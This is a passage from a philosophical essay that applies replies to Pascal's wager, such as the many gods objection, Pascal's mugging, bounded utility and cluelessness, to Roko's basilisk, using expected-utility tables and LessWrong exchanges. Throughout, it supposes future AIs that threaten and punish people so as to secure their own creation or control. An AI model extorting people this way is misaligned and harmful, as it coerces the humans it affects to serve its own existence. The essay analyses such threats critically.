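Paul Bartha tried to answer the many gods objection without first determining which god is most likely to exist. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007), he replaced infinite utilities with relative ones. Graham Oppy explains in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018) that this method counts salvation as 1 and every finite outcome as 0 by comparison. If *p* is the probability that God exists, wagering for God is then worth *p* and tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worth *p*/2, so the two no longer tie.

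In *Many gods, many wagers* (2012), Bartha added a condition on what the person may believe. The wager is supposed to make people more confident in a god because believing in him would benefit them, so he asked what would happen if they took it repeatedly. In each round, they multiply the probability of each god by the expected value of wagering on that god, then divide by the average expected value of all the wagers, weighted by the current probabilities. Suppose a jealous god saves only his own followers, a very nice god saves everyone, and each has a probability of 1/2. Wagering on the jealous god is worth 1, since the person is saved in both cases. Wagering on the nice god is worth 1/2, and the average is 3/4. The jealous god's probability therefore rises to 2/3, then to 6/7, and continues towards 1.

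Bartha required beliefs to be stable, meaning they return to the same values after a small disturbance, even if someone introduces a new god. Among the types of god he considered, full confidence in one jealous god passes this test. He conjectured that if Pascal's defenders could meet all the other objections, the many gods objection would add nothing to them. He was unsure, however, whether other types of god might also pass the test.

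Oppy suggests a "jealous cartel", a group of gods who each save the followers of any member. Suppose a lone jealous god and two members of a cartel start with a probability of 1/3 each. A wager on the lone god is worth 1/3, and a wager on either cartel member is worth 2/3. The lone god's probability falls to 1/5 after one round and to about 6 percent after two. A bigger cartel would do better still. A person's final beliefs therefore depend on which gods she included at the start and how likely she thought they were, so Bartha has not removed the need to estimate probabilities.

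It is also hard to see why a god's existence should become more probable because believing in him would be beneficial, and Oppy shares this doubt. He ends with the example of a god who rewards people for acting virtuously and refusing to wager at all. Bartha's procedure can't accommodate this god because it raises a god's probability only when people wager on him.

### The atheist's wager

The *atheist's wager*, which Martin set out in his 1990 book *Atheism: A Philosophical Justification*, also involves a god who cares about conduct. If a benevolent god exists, a good life brings an infinite reward and an evil life an infinite loss, whether or not the person believed. If no such god exists, a good life still leaves the world a little better and an evil life leaves it a little worse. A good life is therefore the better choice in both cases, and belief makes no difference.

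Martin's advice is much like the conscience policy, but his reasons are different. He doesn't need any threats to balance, because all the supernatural rewards and punishments in his table favour goodness. They do so only because he leaves out any god who would punish a good life. Martin invented the Perverse Master himself, and a similar god who dislikes good deeds instead of belief is easy to imagine. If the table included such a god, a good life would no longer be the better choice in every case.

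Suppose that a woman's conscience favours a good life over a bad one by 3, and that a god who rewards goodness would add 10 to the expected utility of the good life. The good life is then better by 13. If there is also a god who punishes goodness with an expected harm of 10, the reward and the harm cancel, and the good life is better by 3. If only the god who punishes goodness is possible, the good life is worse by 7. Martin's advice holds up when both gods are possible, but his reason for it does not, because the cancellation reply would work even if both gods were wicked.

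The two arguments also use different standards of goodness. To earn Martin's infinite reward, the woman has to live well by the judgement of a benevolent god, which might differ from her own. Under the conscience policy, she follows her own values, even if a perfect being would find them mistaken. An AI that rewarded good conduct could support her conscience as Martin's god does, but only if it agreed with her about what was good.

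### From gods to AIs

Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in *Implicit Religion*, examines what the basilisk owes to older religious arguments. She asks why an openly atheist community that regards religion as the opposite of rationality returns to religious themes and expects a superintelligence that acts with aims of its own. This helps explain why the story took hold, but an argument isn't unsound because it resembles a religious one, and the resemblance doesn't guarantee that the replies to Pascal will work against the basilisk.

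People who argue about the basilisk online have used the comparison more directly, and some have borrowed the name "many gods" for the idea that AIs with opposite demands cancel out. The usual answer is that people build AIs for particular purposes, so some possible AIs are much more likely to exist than others. This reply is similar to Jordan's appeal to tradition, but it has a better basis, because developers' intentions affect which AIs exist, whereas a religious tradition presumably has no effect on which gods do.

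The basic criticism of Pascal's table applies equally to the basilisk. Anyone who considers only the AI that punishes people for not helping has left out the columns for other possible AIs.

Other parts of the debate don't carry over. A standard objection to Pascal is that nobody can simply decide to believe in God, but the programmer can help to build an AI without believing anything new. Bartha's procedure therefore doesn't apply either, because the programmer has no reason to think A more likely just because obeying it would benefit her.

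If the threatened harms are finite, the lean is always well defined, and two threats can cancel exactly. But the programmer then can't use the ambitious version of the many gods objection, in which the mere possibility of a rival is enough. If A and B each threaten her with *h* units of harm and her conscience favours declining by 3, she does better to help A whenever

*p*A − *p*B > 3 / *h*.

This is Duncan's condition applied to threats instead of salvation. For harms of 10,000, declining remains the better choice only if A's probability exceeds B's by less than 0.0003. If A's is 0.001, for example, B's must be above 0.0007. Larger harms require an even closer match, which brings the programmer near what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, where a tiny chance of an enormous stake could decide the choice by itself.

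## AIs whose threats are unequal

The main objection to the cancellation reply is that the threats need not balance. A's and B's threats balanced in the running example only because the example gave them equal probability and harm. The person who asked LessWrong about acausal extortion accepted that an AI like B was possible, but thought the probabilities were more likely to favour obeying the basilisk than defying it. Whether such an imbalance should change what the programmer does depends on its size.

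### How much imbalance conscience can bear

B's probability stays at 0.001 and both harms stay at 10,000, so helping A scores −10. The programmer's conscience still favours declining by 3. Only pA, the probability that A exists and punishes her for declining, varies in the table.

| pA | Expected harm of declining | Score for declining | Score for helping A | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
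| 0.0008 | 8 | −5 | −10 | Decline, by 5 |
| 0.0010 | 10 | −7 | −10 | Decline, by 3 |
| 0.0012 | 12 | −9 | −10 | Decline, by 1 |
| 0.0013 | 13 | −10 | −10 | Tie |
| 0.0014 | 14 | −11 | −10 | Help A, by 1 |

At 0.0012 the threats no longer cancel, but the lean towards helping A is only 2 and her conscience outweighs it. Exact balance is therefore sufficient for the conscience policy but not necessary. She should decline whenever

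pA × hA − pB × hB < V(not-X) − V(X),

that is, whenever the lean towards helping is smaller than what her conscience has at stake. The top row of the table shows that an imbalance can also work in her favour. If A is less likely than B, the threats give her a further reason to do what she already thinks right.

The stronger her conviction, the larger the imbalance needed to outweigh it. If she thought helping A was seriously wrong, and her conscience favoured declining by 30, helping and declining would tie at a pA of 0.004, four times B's probability. If she had only a mild preference of 0.5 for declining, they would tie at 0.00105.

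How much more likely A can be than B also depends on the weight of the threats. If B's threat weighs 10, she can still follow her conscience as long as A is no more than 1.3 times as likely as B. If B's probability were only 0.00001, its threat would weigh 0.1, and A could be up to 31 times as likely. A threat that weighs less than 3, the weight of her conscience, can't change her decision even if no other AI opposes it, so she needs a counter-threat only against heavier ones.

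The forum contributor who estimated the effect of their own conduct at 1 in 10 billion allowed for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. Even at the upper end of that range, 1 in 100 million, the lean would be only 0.0001, and it would hardly matter whether the threats cancelled.

The questioner also wrote that a terrible outcome would be worth preventing even if its probability were 1 percent instead of 50. That is reasonable if she can prevent it, and it is a reason to take the threats seriously, but it doesn't show that they are unequal. If A and B each had a probability of 1 percent, the expected harm would be 100 whichever option she took, and the lean would be zero.

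### Simplicity

The questioner, Horosphere, who returned to the subject in a post of April 2026, gave several reasons to expect the threats to favour obedience overall. One was that a simple basilisk (A) is more likely than one that punishes people for obeying A (B). B has to consider A's threat, expect some people to give in to it, and decide to act against them, while A only has to want help. Lycan and Schlesinger used simplicity in a similar way to favour a perfect god over one who loves a particular number.

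Suppose A and B are alike except for this further step, and B has a 50 percent chance of taking it. B's probability then drops to 0.0005. Helping A scores −5 and declining scores −7, so the programmer should obey. She should follow her conscience only if B's chance of taking the step is above 70 percent.

Interstice replied that many other possible AIs would have an incentive to treat people who gave in the way B does, and the questioner agreed. This weakens the argument a good deal, because the argument compared one basilisk with one opponent. If two AIs could act as B does, each with a probability of 0.0005, their threats add up to 10 and again balance A's. Adding other simple basilisks doesn't tip the balance back toward helping A, because an AI that punishes everyone who doesn't help it will punish the programmer whether she helps A or declines.

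The questioner also argued that if one AI wants to fill the universe with spherical water planets, an AI with exactly the reverse goals is much less likely, because completely reversing a goal is more complicated than wanting something else. The questioner added that the goals of AIs people on Earth might build would be a tiny and closely related part of all possible goals. Both claims are plausible, but B doesn't need the reverse of A's goals to oppose A. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with anything else would need the same space, so it would lose if A succeeded.

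Another contributor claimed to be already committed to opposing AIs that deliberately do the reverse of what others value, along with anyone who helps such AIs. The questioner asked what would happen if each level of enforcers punished the one below forever, with a basilisk at every second level. If every level weighs half as much as the one below, A's 10 is followed by 5 for those who punish its helpers, 2.5 for those who punish people for siding with them, and so on. The harms of declining to help A add up to about 13.3 and those of helping to about 6.7. The lean toward helping A is therefore about 6.7, and it would still be about 5.3 if each level weighed 90 percent as much as the last. An endless series that starts with A and steadily loses weight therefore still favors helping A, so it doesn't leave the agent free to follow her conscience.

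The contributor didn't expect A to start with the advantage. On this view, a general rule against the harm A threatens is simpler than the odd, specific reasons an AI might have for inflicting it, and the agents who cooperate to uphold the rule would be the strongest. The contributor didn't estimate how much stronger they would be, but the argument shows that simplicity can favour either side. B's threat is complicated if it is only a reply to A, but may be no more complicated than A's if it applies a general policy against extortion.

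### Salience

The questioner also thought that the familiar basilisk was more of a *Schelling point*, a choice that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. Many people have heard of an AI that punishes those who don't help it. Fewer have heard of B, so fewer would act on B's threat, and B would gain less by making it.

Interstice answered that what stands out to "largely clueless humans" has very little effect on which AI comes to exist. The questioner accepted this, but said that it could still affect what an AI chooses to do once it exists. Suppose A and B each have a 0.01 chance of existing and, if they exist, a 0.1 chance of punishing anyone, which multiply to the 0.001 of the running example. Interstice's reply concerns only the chance of existing, while the questioner's point concerns the chance of punishing. If fame raised A's chance of punishing from 0.1 to 0.14,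 pA would be 0.0014 and the programmer should obey, even though A was no more likely to exist.

So interstice's reply doesn't remove the lean toward A, but the basilisk's fame may be weaker evidence for that lean than the questioner assumed. The basilisk is famous largely as a bad argument, and one contributor pointed out that such a threat is unlikely to work when most people give it little credence. The people who do take it seriously are also the most likely to have looked up the objections. One of the most common objections is that an AI could make the opposite demand, so B has much of the same small audience as A.

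Interstice also doubted that humans have any idea what would stand out to superintelligences. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that civilisations with no physical contact would do better to work out what the others broadly value than to bargain with one at a time. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong guide for anxious readers, compares humanity among such civilisations to a child in a room full of adults. If that is roughly right, a story that stands out on one internet forum may not stand out to an AI. This is a reason to distrust the questioner's argument, but not to think that A and B are equally likely to punish anyone.

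### The wish to be created

The questioner's best reason for expecting the threats to be unequal was that existing is useful to almost any AI, so one that wants not to be created is unlikely. Interstice answered that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. B can therefore want to exist, just as A does, and for that reason want people not to help A. The same premise gives both AIs a motive to threaten the programmer. Unlike the appeals to ignorance, this argument is about the AIs themselves, and it could show that the threats really do balance.

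The questioner replied that a slightly altered superintelligence would probably regard itself as almost the same being, as a person does after losing one brain cell, so helping one version might be no loss to another. Interstice said that if people could only alter an AI slightly, it would have no reason to threaten them. The questioner thought an AI might care about even a tiny change in its chance of controlling a universe. Interstice answered that whatever AI lost that chance would then care too. Interstice complained that they were going in circles, but this last point can be put into numbers.

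Suppose that the programmer's help would raise A's chance of controlling the future by one in a million. The chances of all the other outcomes must then fall by one in a million in total. Suppose also that every AI that punishes people does so in proportion to how much their conduct reduced its chance of control, and that A's threat adds 10 to the expected harm of declining. If every other outcome is control by an AI that would punish her for its reduced chance, those AIs' threats together add 10 to the expected harm of helping, and the opposing threats cancel exactly.

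But some of that loss may fall on outcomes in which nobody is punished, such as a harmless AI or no powerful AI at all. If 30 percent of the loss falls there, the threats against helping come to 7. Helping then scores −7 and declining scores 3 − 10 = −7, which is a tie. Declining, which her conscience favors, scores higher only if more than 70 percent of the loss falls on AIs that punish people.

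Proportional punishment is a strong assumption, though it is close to the questioner's own definition of the basilisk as an AI that punishes people to the extent that they did not try to make it more likely to exist. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much of the loss would fall on AIs that punish. It might be most of the loss if people are choosing among several dangerous designs, or almost none if the alternative to A is that people stop building such systems.

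The questioner also argued that the basilisk remains a threat if a single AI ends up in control, with no others to restrain it. Interstice replied that the case of A and B still applies as long as more than one AI could be the one in control. That is correct, because the programmer must choose before she knows which AI will be in control, so she must include both threats in the sum.

### AIs with roughly human values

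Interstice guessed that AIs with something like human values may be the largest single group of possible future AIs. This group could be the largest without being a majority. Developers might partly succeed in giving an AI such values. If they fail, its values will be more or less random, and random values can vary so much that no other group is likely to be as large. Interstice added that AIs descended from language models might see humans as something like their ancestors.

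The questioner said this was part of one of the strongest arguments against the basilisk, but suspected that AIs without human values would ally against those that had them. Interstice saw no reason why they would, since those AIs would probably differ from one another as much as from the human-like ones.

AIs that care about humans would presumably be less inclined to punish them, although Roko's original basilisk was supposed to be benevolent. The programmer would be safer if this group were large, but the remaining threats wouldn't necessarily balance. Suppose the threats initially balance at 10 each, and we then give 40 percent of the total probability to human-like AIs that punish nobody. A's threat falls to 6. If she helped A, the human-like AIs would also bear about 40 percent of the loss without punishing her, so the threats against helping fall to 60 percent of 6, or 3.6. Helping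 now scores −3.6 and declining scores −3. She should still decline, but the margin has shrunk from 3 to 0.6.

### Ignorance and self-doubt

When interstice asked whether these arguments showed that we know too little to be confident about what future extorters want, the questioner agreed but added that this "doesn't mean that the probabilities all cancel out". The questioner was right, because being unable to tell whether pA is 0.0008 or 0.0014 doesn't show that it is 0.001. It may be better to use a range of probabilities.

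Not knowing what the AIs would demand doesn't help the questioner's case either. In the April 2026 post, the questioner put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the basilisk will not punish people, because the harm would be so great. The programmer could equally demand proof that B won't punish her for helping A. She won't get proof in either case, and if she requires it only for A, she is assuming the imbalance between the threats that she was trying to establish.

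Horosphere told another reader that one reason for not working through particular possible worlds was that their proportions matter, so no single world is enough to decide what to do. The lean likewise depends on every AI that might punish either option. Simplicity, salience and the wish to be created might all suggest that the lean favours obedience, but the programmer can't tell from them whether it is 2 or 4, and her decision depends on which.

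Interstice also recommended falling back on common sense when an abstract argument is compelling but hard to evaluate, because anxiety can make its conclusions seem more plausible than they are. The questioner objected that this means trusting one intuition over another because more people share it, and that common sense is often wrong about things humans did not evolve to deal with. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that people who have been distressed about the basilisk for more than a week should consider whether they are still trying to answer a question or are caught in a spiral of anxiety, though it acknowledges that this is hard for them to tell.

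The programmer can include such self-doubt without appealing to majority opinion. Suppose her reasoning gives a lean of 4 towards helping A, but she thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being worthless. If it is worthless, she has no idea which way the threats lean, and she takes the average to be zero. Her overall estimate is then 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, which is too small to outweigh her conscience. This works only if she had not already allowed for her doubts when she arrived at the 4. It also assumes that her mistakes are equally likely to favour either side, but if fear distorts her reasoning, it probably exaggerates A's threat.

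### Rival demands and opposite demands

Threats can also be unequal when the AIs are equally likely and equally harsh. An AI that wants to be created would most naturally demand help for itself. If A and B each punish everyone who doesn't help them, the programmer can't meet both demands, but the demands aren't opposites, because staying out violates both. Staying out carries an expected harm of 20, while helping one AI carries 10. Her conscience would have to favour staying out by more than 10 to outweigh the difference.

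Adding more rivals doesn't change this. With five AIs of the same weight, she faces an expected harm of 50 if she helps none and 40 if she helps one, so the lean is still 10. It shrinks only if the same total is divided among more AIs. If three AIs share a total expected harm of 10, helping one avoids about 3.3, and she should obey. If four share it, helping one avoids only 2.5, and she should follow her conscience. Pointing out that there are many possible AIs is therefore not enough, because the threat from each must also be small.

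Her position improves if the AIs punish a rival's helpers more than they punish bystanders. Suppose each AI adds 10 to a bystander's expected harm and 17 to that of someone who helps its rival. She now expects 17 in harm from B if she helps A, and still expects 20 in total if she stays out. The threats therefore favor helping A by 3, the largest difference at which she can still follow her conscience. If the penalty for helping a rival were 20, the threats would cancel completely.

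Proportional punishment gives exactly that result if A and B are the only possible outcomes. Compared with helping B, staying out lowers B's chance of existing, and helping A lowers it twice as much, so B's penalty rises from 10 to 20. If only half of A's gain came from lowering B's chance, and the rest came from outcomes that punish nobody, B's penalty for helping A would be 15. The lean towards helping would be 5, and she should obey. The break-even point is again 70 percent. With flat penalties, where an AI punishes everyone who didn't help it equally, there is no break-even point, and staying out remains the most dangerous choice however strongly the AIs compete.

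## A small imbalance with enormous stakes

The larger the threatened harm, the more closely the threats have to balance before the programmer can follow her conscience. If each AI threatens a harm of 10⁹ instead of 10,000, and each still has a probability of about 0.001, she should help A if its probability exceeds B's by more than 3 × 10⁻⁹.

| Harm each AI threatens | Largest excess of pA over pB that her conscience can outweigh | As a share of pB = 0.001 |
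|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 30% |
| 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3% |
| 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003% |

If pA is 0.00100001, for example, the lean is 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ = 10, and she should obey.

Nobody can claim to know that two such probabilities match so closely. Even if the programmer could observe a hundred trillion histories like her own and count the punishments, her estimate would typically be wrong by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. If the imbalance favoured B and so supported her conscience, her decision would still depend almost entirely on the threats rather than on her own values.

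### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many 3s in it. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number is so large that multiplying it by any ordinary tiny probability still leaves an enormous number.

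Under a common formal version of Occam's razor, a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. The probability of a hypothesis before any evidence depends on how long a computer program must be to describe it, and halves with each extra bit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, explains that a story needing more than 332 bits has a probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, low enough to offset a claim to affect 10¹⁰⁰ lives. To offset a claim to affect 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, the story would need about 10¹⁰⁰ bits, but it can be far shorter because that number of lives takes only a few words to describe.

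*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses smaller numbers and a promise instead of a threat. A mugger without a gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep the promise. That makes the promise worth 100 expected happy days, more than the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky thought these numbers were too small to raise the real problem, since he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸.

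Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal says he might give 1 chance in 1,000 to getting ten times his money back, but much less to getting 20,000 livres. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, noted that the mugger doesn't object to Pascal giving the larger payoff a lower probability. If Pascal's confidence always fell as fast as the promises grew, larger promises wouldn't help the mugger. pA could fall in the same way as the threatened harm grows, because A would have little reason to spend resources on more harm than it needs to secure obedience. But for the threat to keep the weight of 10 it had in the running example, pA would have to fall from 0.001 to 0.00000001 as the harm rose from 10⁴ to 10⁹. The programmer would need a good reason to expect so steep a fall.

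One reader of Yudkowsky's original post argued that the possibilities cancel out because refusing to pay might as easily save people as kill them. The reader compared this to typing "QWERTYUIOP", which nobody avoids even though it might conceivably cause a disaster in some outside world. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, so the stranger's threat makes refusing more likely to kill people than to save them.

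Yudkowsky also rejects exact cancellation. Nothing in mathematics requires the two possibilities to balance, and even if they balanced beforehand, the stranger's words would be slightly better evidence for one than for the other. Suppose pA and pB both start at exactly 0.001, and the programmer reads a forum post that makes A more likely by one part in 100,000. The lean becomes 10, and she should obey. An equally weak argument for B the next day would restore the balance, so what she ought to do could change with every post she read.

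A sends no message, so she has no stated threat to break the tie. Any imbalance has to come from other considerations, such as an AI's wish to be created. This makes an imbalance harder to establish, but it is no reason to expect the two sides to match to within a few billionths.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings. When the lean was 4, self-doubt was enough to leave the programmer free to follow her conscience. If her reasoning gave a lean of 10,000, she would have to be more than 99.97 percent sure that the reasoning was worthless to remain free to do so.

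### A limit on how bad things can be

One solution is bounded utility, which limits how good or bad any outcome can count as being. If the limit is 2,000 and A's threat has a probability of 0.001, the threat can weigh at most 2, and the programmer can follow her conscience even if B doesn't exist. With a limit of 10,000, the threat could weigh 10, and she would need B to offset most of it. A limit therefore restores the conscience policy without cancellation only if it is below 3 divided by A's probability. A higher limit still helps, because the threats then need to balance only roughly.

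In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) doubt that badness has such a limit, since further years of a bad life don't seem to matter less as they accumulate. A limit also leads to very risky choices. If some harm counts for 1,990 out of a possible 2,000, making it a million times larger can add at most 10. The programmer would then accept a 50 percent chance of the larger harm to avoid a certain loss of 6.

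Their other objection is that a limit makes decisions depend on distant events. If enough terrible things had already happened in remote galaxies, the world might be so close to the limit that further harm here hardly counted. A's threat would then weigh very little, but so would any harm she felt morally bound to prevent.

The programmer also has no independent reason to set the limit at 2,000 instead of 10,000. If she chooses the lower number because it lets her follow her conscience, she has assumed the conclusion.

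### A penalty on claims to great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested reducing the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people one could affect if it were true. Only a few people can decide the fate of *n* others, so the chance that a random person is one of them is roughly 1/*n*. Multiplying this chance by *n* gives about the same expected effect however large *n* is. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty. In 2013 he thought that combining it with the penalty for complexity was the best available solution, though he still considered the problem wide open.

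However, someone who applies the penalty strictly may be unable to learn that they matter. Yudkowsky imagines the stranger tearing open the sky to prove his powers. The victim still can't believe in a chance to save 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ people, because no human could ever receive enough evidence. A physicist would also have to reject a simple and well-supported theory of dark energy if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants.

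In a milder version, the victim updates on the evidence in the ordinary way. If the torn sky makes the stranger's claim a billion times more likely, paying five dollars has an expected value of about a billion lives, however many the stranger promised. The victim pays while still almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky thought this more sensible than ignoring the sky, but he was still uneasy about it.

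The penalty doesn't obviously apply to an AI that would punish only the programmer, because her choice would then affect only one person. We could extend it by counting moments instead of people. A large harm to one person would presumably have to last a long time, and few moments in a very long life decide what happens in all the others. Suppose this keeps the weight of A's threat at 10, so that a harm of 10⁹ has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the same is true of B. As in the original example, A could then be up to 30 percent more likely than B before the programmer had to obey. The threats would still have to cancel approximately, but no longer to within a few parts in a million.

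Even this protection could disappear if she learned more about A. Offsetting a penalty of one in a billion takes only about 30 bits of evidence, and Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Most of what she sees has nothing to do with A, but strong evidence that someone was building such an AI could easily overcome the penalty.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

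In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who maximise expected utility in cases like Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death without gaining anything. If pA and pB are both below the cut-off, the programmer can ignore both threats and follow her conscience, whether or not they cancel out.

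Monton's rule doesn't help if both probabilities are about 0.001, which is too high to ignore when the harm is serious. The rule applies to the probabilities themselves, not to the tiny difference between 0.00100001 and 0.001. The agent could try ignoring small differences instead, treating two options as equally dangerous if their probabilities of punishment differ by less than one in a million. But in a series of options where the probability rises by half a millionth at each step, 2,000 steps lead from 0.001 to 0.002. She would have to treat every neighbouring pair as equally dangerous while admitting that the last option was twice as dangerous as the first.

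The rule also has the same weakness as dilution. If a million slightly different AIs took A's place, she might ignore each one, even though their total probability is 0.001. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which almost ignores a very bad outcome only if the probability of anything at least that bad is below the cut-off. This would count the million AIs together. But a huge harm with a probability just below the cut-off would still matter less than a trivial harm with a probability just above it, and they find this untenable.

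Some writers have tried to make the cut-off less arbitrary. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post from 2015, argues that very small probabilities violate an implicit assumption of expected utility theory, though it admits that some arbitrariness remains. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is sometimes too coarse to determine such small numbers, which can be a good reason to round them down to zero. The programmer's evidence is too coarse to distinguish 0.00100001 from 0.001. But if she rounds this difference down to zero, she is again assuming that the threats balance, and her evidence doesn't support that either.

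### The case for accepting enormous stakes

Other philosophers think that a large enough stake can justify acting on a tiny probability. Hayden Wilkinson defended this view, which he calls fanaticism, in 2022. Beckstead and Thomas discuss nearly the same view under the name recklessness. The view starts from ordinary cases. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, compares a charity that is certain to save one person with one that has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten people on average, so it has the higher expected utility.

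Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to stop accepting slightly lower chances of much larger rewards. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange seems clearly worth making, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Beckstead and Thomas call someone who refuses one of these exchanges timid, and someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first reckless. They prove that every theory of uncertain choices must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. A non-transitive theory rejects the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

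The same thing can happen with threats. Suppose declining to help A would certainly bring a harm of 4. The programmer's conscience favours declining by only 3, so she obeys. A threat ten times as large and 0.1 percent less likely seems even worse, and repeating the change seems to make it worse again. If she keeps obeying, she eventually acts against her conscience because of a harm that will almost certainly never occur. If she stops, she must explain why one of these tenfold increases didn't make the threat worse. This is a strong argument against ignoring tiny probabilities, and Beckstead and Thomas add that our intuitions about such enormous numbers may be unreliable.

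But recklessness also has serious drawbacks. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected utility is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. A reckless person would therefore exchange any prize they won, however large, for a chance to play again. Recklessness also makes the slightest chance of an infinite reward better than any guaranteed finite one, which brings back the problems of Pascal's wager.

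Recklessness doesn't necessarily support obeying A either. If the programmer includes every imaginable AI, and the threatened harms grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the expected harm has no finite total for either option. She then can't say that the threats cancel or that they support obeying A, so she can't use expected utility to decide.

Some philosophers have recently defended the middle view that rationality permits a range of attitudes towards tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. If rationality permits the programmer to ignore A's threat, she is free to follow her conscience even if the opposing threats don't cancel out. But it may also permit someone else with the same evidence to obey A.

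### Is the basilisk a mugging?

Horosphere had asked the forum for a better reason to ignore the basilisk than the usual reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger. In the April 2026 post, Horosphere argued that the basilisk is not a mugging because its probability is not tiny. Many people expect a superintelligent AI, while nobody expects to meet a stranger with magic powers. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* likewise says that a mugging needs both enormous stakes and a very small probability, and that people sometimes wrongly apply the name to anything with high stakes.

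But pA is smaller than the probability that a superintelligence will exist, because the AI must also have the goals Horosphere imagines and actually punish people who declined to help it. One answer in the forum thread cited an earlier argument in which someone asked whether the relevant probability could be below 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who has worked with Yudkowsky, replied, "Flatly: yes." If pA were 10⁻²⁴, A would have to threaten a harm of more than 3 × 10²⁴ for its threat alone to outweigh the programmer's conscience.

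An argument can also be a mugging even if its assumptions are realistic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger in a pub who asks for a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the extremely small chance that everyday actions will affect it. Similarly, pA and pB could both be 0.001, far too high for a mugging, and differ by only 10⁻⁸. The case for helping A would then depend entirely on that difference. Horosphere may be right that a superintelligence is likely, but that alone doesn't show which threat is more probable.

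Interstice, who had warned that anxiety distorts such judgements, called it a mugging for a different reason. In Interstice's view, a person who treats an anxious guess as a probability is being "pascal's-mugged" by their own brain. This describes the programmer's situation well, because A never tells her how much harm it would do or how likely it is. She has to estimate both herself, and fear may raise her estimates.

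Horosphere asks readers to imagine that they had given the basilisk a probability of 0.1 percent, ignored it and turned out to be wrong. People often use a figure like 0.1 percent to mean only that something is unlikely but possible. With a harm of 10⁹, A's threat has a weight of a million if its probability is 0.1 percent, but only 0.1 if its probability is 1 in 10 billion. The programmer may not know which probability is closer to the truth. Her anxiety is a reason to distrust the higher one, but it doesn't show that the lower one is right.

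## An agent that cannot say which threat is likelier

So far the programmer has had a number for each threat, even when she doubted it. But she may have no single number that expresses how likely she thinks A is to punish her. Having no idea which threat is greater is different from believing that they are equal, so her ignorance doesn't mean that the threats cancel out. Someone who believes that two parcels weigh exactly the same will expect a coin placed on one of them to make it the heavier one. But the coin won't help someone who has never lifted either parcel tell which is heavier.

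### When ignorance justifies equal probabilities

Under the principle of indifference, the programmer would treat the two threats as equally likely because she has no reason to think either likelier, but the probabilities the principle gives depend on how she lists the possibilities. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) suggests that the principle may not apply where no list is especially natural, as when someone guesses the colour of the next book from a shelf. That suggestion is harder to defend for continuous quantities, which people can often measure on several scales that all seem natural.

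Suppose the programmer thinks pA is somewhere between 0.0005 and 0.002. If she spreads her belief evenly over that interval, her average is 0.00125. If she thinks in multiples instead, so that a value between 0.0005 and 0.001 is as likely as one between 0.001 and 0.002, her average is about 0.00108. With pB at 0.001 and both harms at 10,000, the threats don't cancel in either case, and the lean towards helping A is 2.5 with the first average and 0.8 with the second. Her conscience favours declining by 3, so she should decline either way. If it favoured declining by 2, her decision would depend on which average she used.

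Many philosophers have abandoned the principle because of these problems, but Greaves thinks this goes too far. Medical statistics, for example, usually start from an assumption that favours no particular result. Someone who rejected every such assumption would have no reason to believe a doctor's estimate of their chance of being ill. She concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true, though nobody yet knows how to state it.

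### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people have hardly any idea whether their actions do more good than harm, because most of the consequences lie far in the future. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) illustrates this with Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician in Passau, who told his successor that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

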